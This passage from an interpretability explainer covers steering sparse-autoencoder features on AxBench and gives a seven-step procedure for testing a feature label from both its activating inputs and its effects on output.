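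They tested these features on AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether steered text is fluent, follows the instruction and includes the intended concept. An earlier study had found that SAE features did badly on it. With the new labels, features from several sites came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. Prompting the model to include the concept still worked better.

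Jørgensen and Hansen selected features partly by a score for each feature's effect on the output, but removing this score made only a modest difference. So labels from inputs can predict effects quite well when the match is good. Some of the improvement may have come from choosing a separate strength for each feature, since the earlier study used one strength for all. The results also cover only the best matches, and most features in an SAE may not have such a clear label.

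### Checking a label from both sides

The following procedure combines these precautions with the tests of inputs from earlier sections. It uses a vision feature labelled "branches" as an example.

1. Write down what the label predicts before testing it. The feature should be active on branches without birds and inactive on birds without branches, and strengthening it should make the model describe branches.
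2. Test what activates the feature. Use examples from its whole activation range, inactive examples that closely resemble them, and more than one dataset.
3. Take ordinary images on which the feature is active and scale its activation between zero and double. Record the change for each image as well as the average.
4. Steer at several strengths in both directions, on more than one starting image. Read some of the outputs at each strength, and disregard strengths at which word variety has collapsed.
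5. Repeat the test without steering, with random directions of the same length and with unrelated features. Compare the kind of change as well as its size.
6. If suppressing the feature has no effect, suppress it together with related features. Compare the result with suppressing one feature by the same total amount.
7. Publish the label with the layer, inputs and strengths at which it held. If the feature's causes and effects differ, describe both, as in "active on business competition, promotes talk of war".
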